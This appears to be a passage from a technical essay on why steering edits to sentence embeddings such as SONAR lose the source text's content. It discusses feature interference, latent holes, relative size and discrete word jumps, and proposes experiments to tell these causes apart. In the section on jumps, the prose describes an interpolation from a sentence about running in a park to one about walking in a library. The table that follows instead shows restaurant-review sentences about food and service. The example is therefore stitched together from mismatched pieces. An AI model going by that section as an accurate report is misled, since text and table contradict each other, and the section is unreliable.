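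Lee's suggestion that features which often occur together share a direction is less certain. In the small artificial models in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), pairs of features that were often active together ended up at right angles, which keeps them from interfering with each other. Comparing the cosine similarities of SAE features with how often they occur together would show which pattern holds in sentence embeddings. The growth in the table occurs even with random directions, so it doesn't depend on which pattern holds.

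If interference is the main cause, the unwanted content should be predictable from the features that overlap most with the added direction. An editor could list those features before decoding, then check whether their topics appear in the decoded text.

### Leaving the region the decoder learned

A text decoder is trained on the embeddings of real texts. A stronger edit is more likely to produce a vector far from all of those embeddings, and training doesn't guarantee what the decoder will write for such a vector.

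In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020) tested this idea on Yelp restaurant reviews. They trained a variational autoencoder, without sentiment labels, to represent each sentence with 80 numbers. One of these numbers still predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others were close to chance. To change a review's sentiment, the researchers moved this number by one standard deviation, by two, or to its most extreme value in the training data.

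| Model and edit | Sentiment accuracy (%) | BLEU against source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one standard deviation | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| Standard model, two standard deviations | 57.5 | 11.7 |
| Standard model, extreme value | 88.1 | 4.6 |
| Constrained model | 60.2 | 33.7 |
| Constrained model without the filling loss | 12.3 | 49.3 |

In one example, a customer complained that a pizza had no toppings and was "lacking in flavor". The smallest move left the complaint in place. At two standard deviations, the pizza was "more than fresh" but the food still lacked flavor. At the extreme value, the text praised the service and the food and no longer mentioned the pizza.

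Xu and colleagues then estimated how densely the training sentences fill the embedding space, and compared 1,000 test embeddings before and after the edit. The larger the move, the less likely the edited embeddings were under this estimate. This result alone doesn't establish that the space has holes, because likelihood also falls in a bell-shaped cloud without holes. Shifting every point in such a cloud by δ standard deviations along one coordinate raises the average negative log-likelihood by δ²/2, which is 0.5 for one standard deviation and 2 for two.

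In their second test, Xu and colleagues looked directly for gaps between embeddings. They used an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings and links the groups that overlap. Embeddings from a similar model trained on images formed one connected cloud, but those from the text model formed many separate pieces at every level of detail they tried. An edit can therefore move a text embedding out of one piece and into the space between pieces.

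The constrained model in the table is their remedy. It reserves 16 of the 80 numbers for broad properties such as sentiment and requires their average position **μ** to lie inside a triangle:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = p_1\mathbf{e}_1+p_2\mathbf{e}_2+p_3\mathbf{e}_3, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1$$

The corners $\mathbf{e}_1$, $\mathbf{e}_2$ and $\mathbf{e}_3$ are vectors the model learns, and none of the weights $p_i$ can be negative. An extra "filling" loss spreads the training sentences across the triangle. To change the sentiment, the editor replaces the 16 numbers with the positive or negative corner, so the edited vector stays in a region the decoder was trained on.

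The constrained model changed sentiment about as often as the standard model did at two standard deviations, with nearly three times the BLEU score. Its better coverage may not be the only reason, because it also separates sentiment from other content and uses pretrained word vectors.

Removing the filling loss tests coverage more directly. Accuracy fell to 12.3%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the decoder's failure to recognise the corners. But BLEU rose to 49.3, so these edits mostly left the text unchanged. A decoder that receives an unfamiliar vector may reproduce the original text instead of losing it.

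The standard model provides stronger evidence that a decoder can lose content that is still in the vector. The edit changed only one of the 80 numbers, yet at the extreme value the decoded text kept almost none of the original wording.

### Holes that still produce sentences

Xu and colleagues called these regions vacant. Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, disagreed after searching for holes from the decoder's side. They took small steps through the embedding space and recorded a hole wherever the decoder's output changed unusually sharply for the size of the step:

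$$\text{hole score} = \frac{\text{distance between the decoder's outputs}}{\text{distance between the vectors}}$$

They searched five variational autoencoders, each trained separately on four datasets, and collected 10,000 holes for each combination. They then compared the perplexity of text decoded from the holes, from normal vectors next to them, and from the same positions in an untrained model. For the basic model trained on Yelp, perplexity was 428 for the holes, 386 for the neighbouring vectors and 18,241 for the untrained model. Across all 20 combinations, text from holes had 1% to 15% higher perplexity than text from neighbouring vectors, and text from the untrained model had far higher perplexity than either.

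The holes are therefore not empty, but an untrained network is a weak baseline. The two papers also define holes differently. Xu and colleagues looked for regions where the encoder puts few sentences, while Li and colleagues looked for regions where the decoder's output changes abruptly. A region can meet one definition without meeting the other.

For steering, the examples matter more than the perplexities. One hole decoded to "a crowd smiles at people" and the normal vector beside it to "an old man plays with his dogs". Both sentences are grammatical but have almost nothing in common. An edit that ends in a hole could therefore lose the source's content with little loss of fluency. Li and colleagues searched inside small boxes around the embeddings of training sentences and still found holes close together, so an edit doesn't have to go far to reach one.

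### From small models to SONAR

Li and colleagues' models had a single recurrent layer and 32-number embeddings. SONAR's encoder and decoder have 24 Transformer layers each and started from a translation model, as Zinkovich and colleagues describe. A larger decoder with more training should handle unfamiliar vectors better. But Li and colleagues' models were variational autoencoders, which add noise to their embeddings and pull them towards a single normal distribution, and this helps to fill gaps. SONAR's training has no such term, and its 1,024 dimensions leave far more space to fill. The size and number of holes in the small models are therefore weak evidence about SONAR.

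*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) provides a little direct evidence for the idea that decoded text gets worse when an embedding leaves the space between real sentences. Points on the straight line between two SONAR embeddings decoded to sensible sentences. Another point lay off the line, as far from the midpoint as the two original embeddings but in a random direction. The original sentences described good and bad planning for a "cross-continental journey", but this point decoded to text about a "pernicious intercontinental journey" and "obstacle arrangements" that were "consequently timeless". This is only one example, and its sentences were longer than those on the straight lines.

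Work on large language models suggests that size doesn't remove the problem. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the effect of steering levels off as strength increases, while perplexity and repetition rise sharply. Safeguards against unnatural changes in the hidden state's length or direction made the text more fluent with the same steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model to move steered hidden states back towards natural ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this improved the trade-off between expressing a concept clearly and keeping the text fluent.

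Both results concern fluency, so a similar remedy for sentence embeddings would need a separate test of fidelity.

### The edit outweighs the source

Even without interference or unfamiliar regions, a large edit could outweigh the source embedding. After an edit at α = 4 and rescaling, the source embedding keeps only 0.24 of its original length.

Shrinking a vector loses information only because the decoder can't read its numbers exactly. Suppose a decoder can distinguish steps of 0.01 in each number. The range from −0.03 to 0.03, typical of a 1,024-dimensional embedding of length 1, contains six steps. At α = 4, rescaling shrinks this range to less than two steps, and the decoder can no longer detect the fine differences between similar sentences.

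In *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) show how limited capacity affects text by training models with a fixed limit on the information an embedding carries about its sentence. They measured the limit in nats. *C* nats can distinguish about $e^C$ equally likely messages, so three nats can distinguish about 20 sentences. The table gives round-trip BLEU scores, based on runs of up to two words, for a model trained on web text.

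| Limit (nats) | Up to 10 words | 11 to 20 words | 21 to 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 21.7 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 35.1 |

When Prokhorov and colleagues limited a model's capacity to 100 nats during training, it preserved short sentences well but lost much of the long ones. If a strong edit also reduces the capacity available for the source text, it should damage a long passage more than a short one. This is only an analogy, because Prokhorov and colleagues didn't edit any embeddings.

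Higher capacity also has a drawback. At 100 nats, the embeddings covered less of the space from which Prokhorov and colleagues drew random vectors, and those vectors decoded to broken sentences such as "it will it, all her". At 3 nats, the output was mostly grammatical, but different vectors sometimes produced the same sentence. When embeddings store more of the source, an edit may therefore be more likely to land in a part of the space they don't cover.

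Relative size also matters in language models. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the hidden state. For a sentence embedding of length 1, this corresponds to an α of at least 1, which turns the embedding at least 45° towards an unrelated feature.

The edits by Xu and colleagues count against relative size as the whole explanation, because they left 79 of the 80 numbers unchanged. Relative size may still have played a part inside the network, where a very large value in the remaining number could dominate the decoder's calculations. If relative size alone explained the loss, a random direction would lose as much of the source as a feature direction of the same length.

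### Text changes in jumps

An embedding can move by any amount, but a sentence can't contain half of one word and half of another. Suppose "software" and "ship" compete for one place in a sentence. The decoder gives "software" a score of 3, and the score of "ship" equals the steering strength α. The probability of "ship" is then

$$P(\text{ship}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\alpha}}$$

The probability of "ship" is 12% at α = 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3 and 73% at 4. This probability changes smoothly, but a decoder that always picks the likelier word writes "software" below α = 3 and "ship" above it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how steering changes next-token probabilities in language models.

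SONAR's usual decoding method keeps the five most promising texts at each step and returns the best one, so its output also changes abruptly. Contra samples randomly, so the switch can happen at different steering strengths on different runs. In both models, a changed word affects the words that follow. Once the decoder has written "ship", "crew" becomes more likely than "programmers", even if the rest of the vector still indicates software.

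An example from Kersting and colleagues shows how the decoded text jumps in SONAR. They moved from the embedding of "I like to run in the park" towards that of "I like to walk in the library". The text had not changed a quarter of the way along. "Run" had become "walk" at the halfway point, and "park" had become "library" at three quarters, so the text already matched the target sentence.

| Distance moved | Food | Service |
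|---|---|---|
| 0% | "food in this restaurant is terrible" | "slow" |
| 25% | "food in this restaurant is terrible" | "slow" |
| 50% | "food in this restaurant is excellent" | "slow" |
| 75% | "cuisine at this eatery is excellent" | "quick" |
| 100% | "cuisine at this eatery is excellent" | "prompt" |

The four equal steps changed zero, one, four and one words. An editor who saw no effect after the first step might double the strength and get the intended change, but doubling it again would replace much more of the sentence.

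A very small move in embedding space can change the facts a sentence states. When Kersting and colleagues inserted "not" into a long sentence about funding, the new SONAR embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Adding an unrelated direction at α = 0.2 turns an embedding of length 1 by the same angle as inserting "not". A move of that size is large enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, though this edit won't necessarily do so.

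Kersting and colleagues also took the embedding of a sentence about regulatory costs and decoded it with ten different small random perturbations. All ten decoded texts kept the main estimate of $29 million, but none kept the range of $7.7 million to $87 million. The range came out in five different forms, including "$77–$87 million" and "$7,700 to $8,700". The paper doesn't show the text decoded from the unperturbed embedding, so encoding and decoding alone may have caused some of the error, but the differences among the wrong ranges come from the perturbations.

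### Vectors that match no sentence

There are finitely many possible sentences of a given length, but the embedding space is continuous, so almost no vector in it is the embedding of a sentence. An edit will therefore nearly always produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and the decoder must still generate text from it.

A trained decoder such as SONAR's writes the text that its training makes most probable for the vector. Vec2text instead searches for the text whose embedding is closest to the vector. If no sentence has exactly that embedding, some distance will remain however many times Vec2text revises its draft. The closest text it finds may also read badly, because a text can be close to the vector without being fluent.

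A small example shows how looking for the nearest sentence can suddenly lose the source. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, one for how nautical a text is and one for how far its subject is from software. The source is at (0, 0). The most nautical text about software, perhaps about navigation programs, is at (1, 0). A text purely about the sea is at (3, 1.5). Adding the nautical direction moves the embedding to (α, 0).

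Up to α = 0.5, the source is still the nearest text. The navigation text is nearest from there until

$$(\alpha-1)^2 = (\alpha-3)^2+1.5^2, \qquad \alpha \approx 2.56$$

Beyond that point, the decoded text no longer mentions software, because the nearest text is the one about the sea. The edit didn't move the embedding away from software, but it gave it more of the nautical feature than any text about software has. A trained decoder doesn't search for the nearest sentence, but it may behave similarly if its training texts contained no strongly nautical writing about software.

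Decoding an edited vector into text and encoding that text again always gives the embedding of a real sentence. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) tested a model that reasons through a series of sentence embeddings. Random noise in the embeddings harmed the model less when it turned each embedding into text and back before the next step.

A series of small edits can still fail. If an edit is too small to change the decoded text, re-encoding that text erases the edit, and the next edit starts from almost the same embedding. In Kersting and colleagues' first example, an editor who moved a quarter of the way and then re-encoded would keep getting text about the run in the park.

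### Remedies and a way to tell the causes apart

Each remedy acts mainly on one cause, and some make another cause worse.

| Remedy | Main target | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the other features with feature gradients | Interference | The embedding may move further from the source |
| Move the edited vector towards real embeddings | Unfamiliar regions | The correction may weaken the edit or change the subject |
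| Use an embedding with more capacity | Relative size | Gaps between sentences may grow |
| Decode several candidates and keep the most faithful one that shows the feature | Jumps | All the candidates may have lost the same facts |

The first drawback appeared in the two-feature example of feature gradients. Reducing the steering strength addresses all four causes of the loss, but it also weakens the wanted feature.

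An experiment could separate the causes by rotating the same embeddings by the same angle in four ways: towards a feature, in a random direction, towards another real sentence, and towards the feature with the other features corrected. It could then compare how many facts from the source each rotation loses, beyond those lost when the text is encoded and decoded without an edit.

If relative size is the main cause, all four edits should lose similar amounts of the original text. If unfamiliar regions are the main cause, moving towards a real sentence should preserve more of the text than moving in a random direction. If interference is the main cause, the corrected edit should preserve more than the uncorrected one, and the unwanted content should match the overlapping features. To look for jumps, the experimenters would repeat each edit in very small steps and record where the words change.

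A second test would show whether the missing content is still in the vector. Experimenters could train a new decoder to recover the original text from edited embeddings, then test it on feature directions not used in training. If it recovered the lost facts, they were still in the vector and the first decoder had missed them. If a powerful decoder with plenty of training also failed, the edit had probably made that information unrecoverable. The test is worth trying because further training of SONAR's decoder alone recovered wording that had seemed lost in the round trip.
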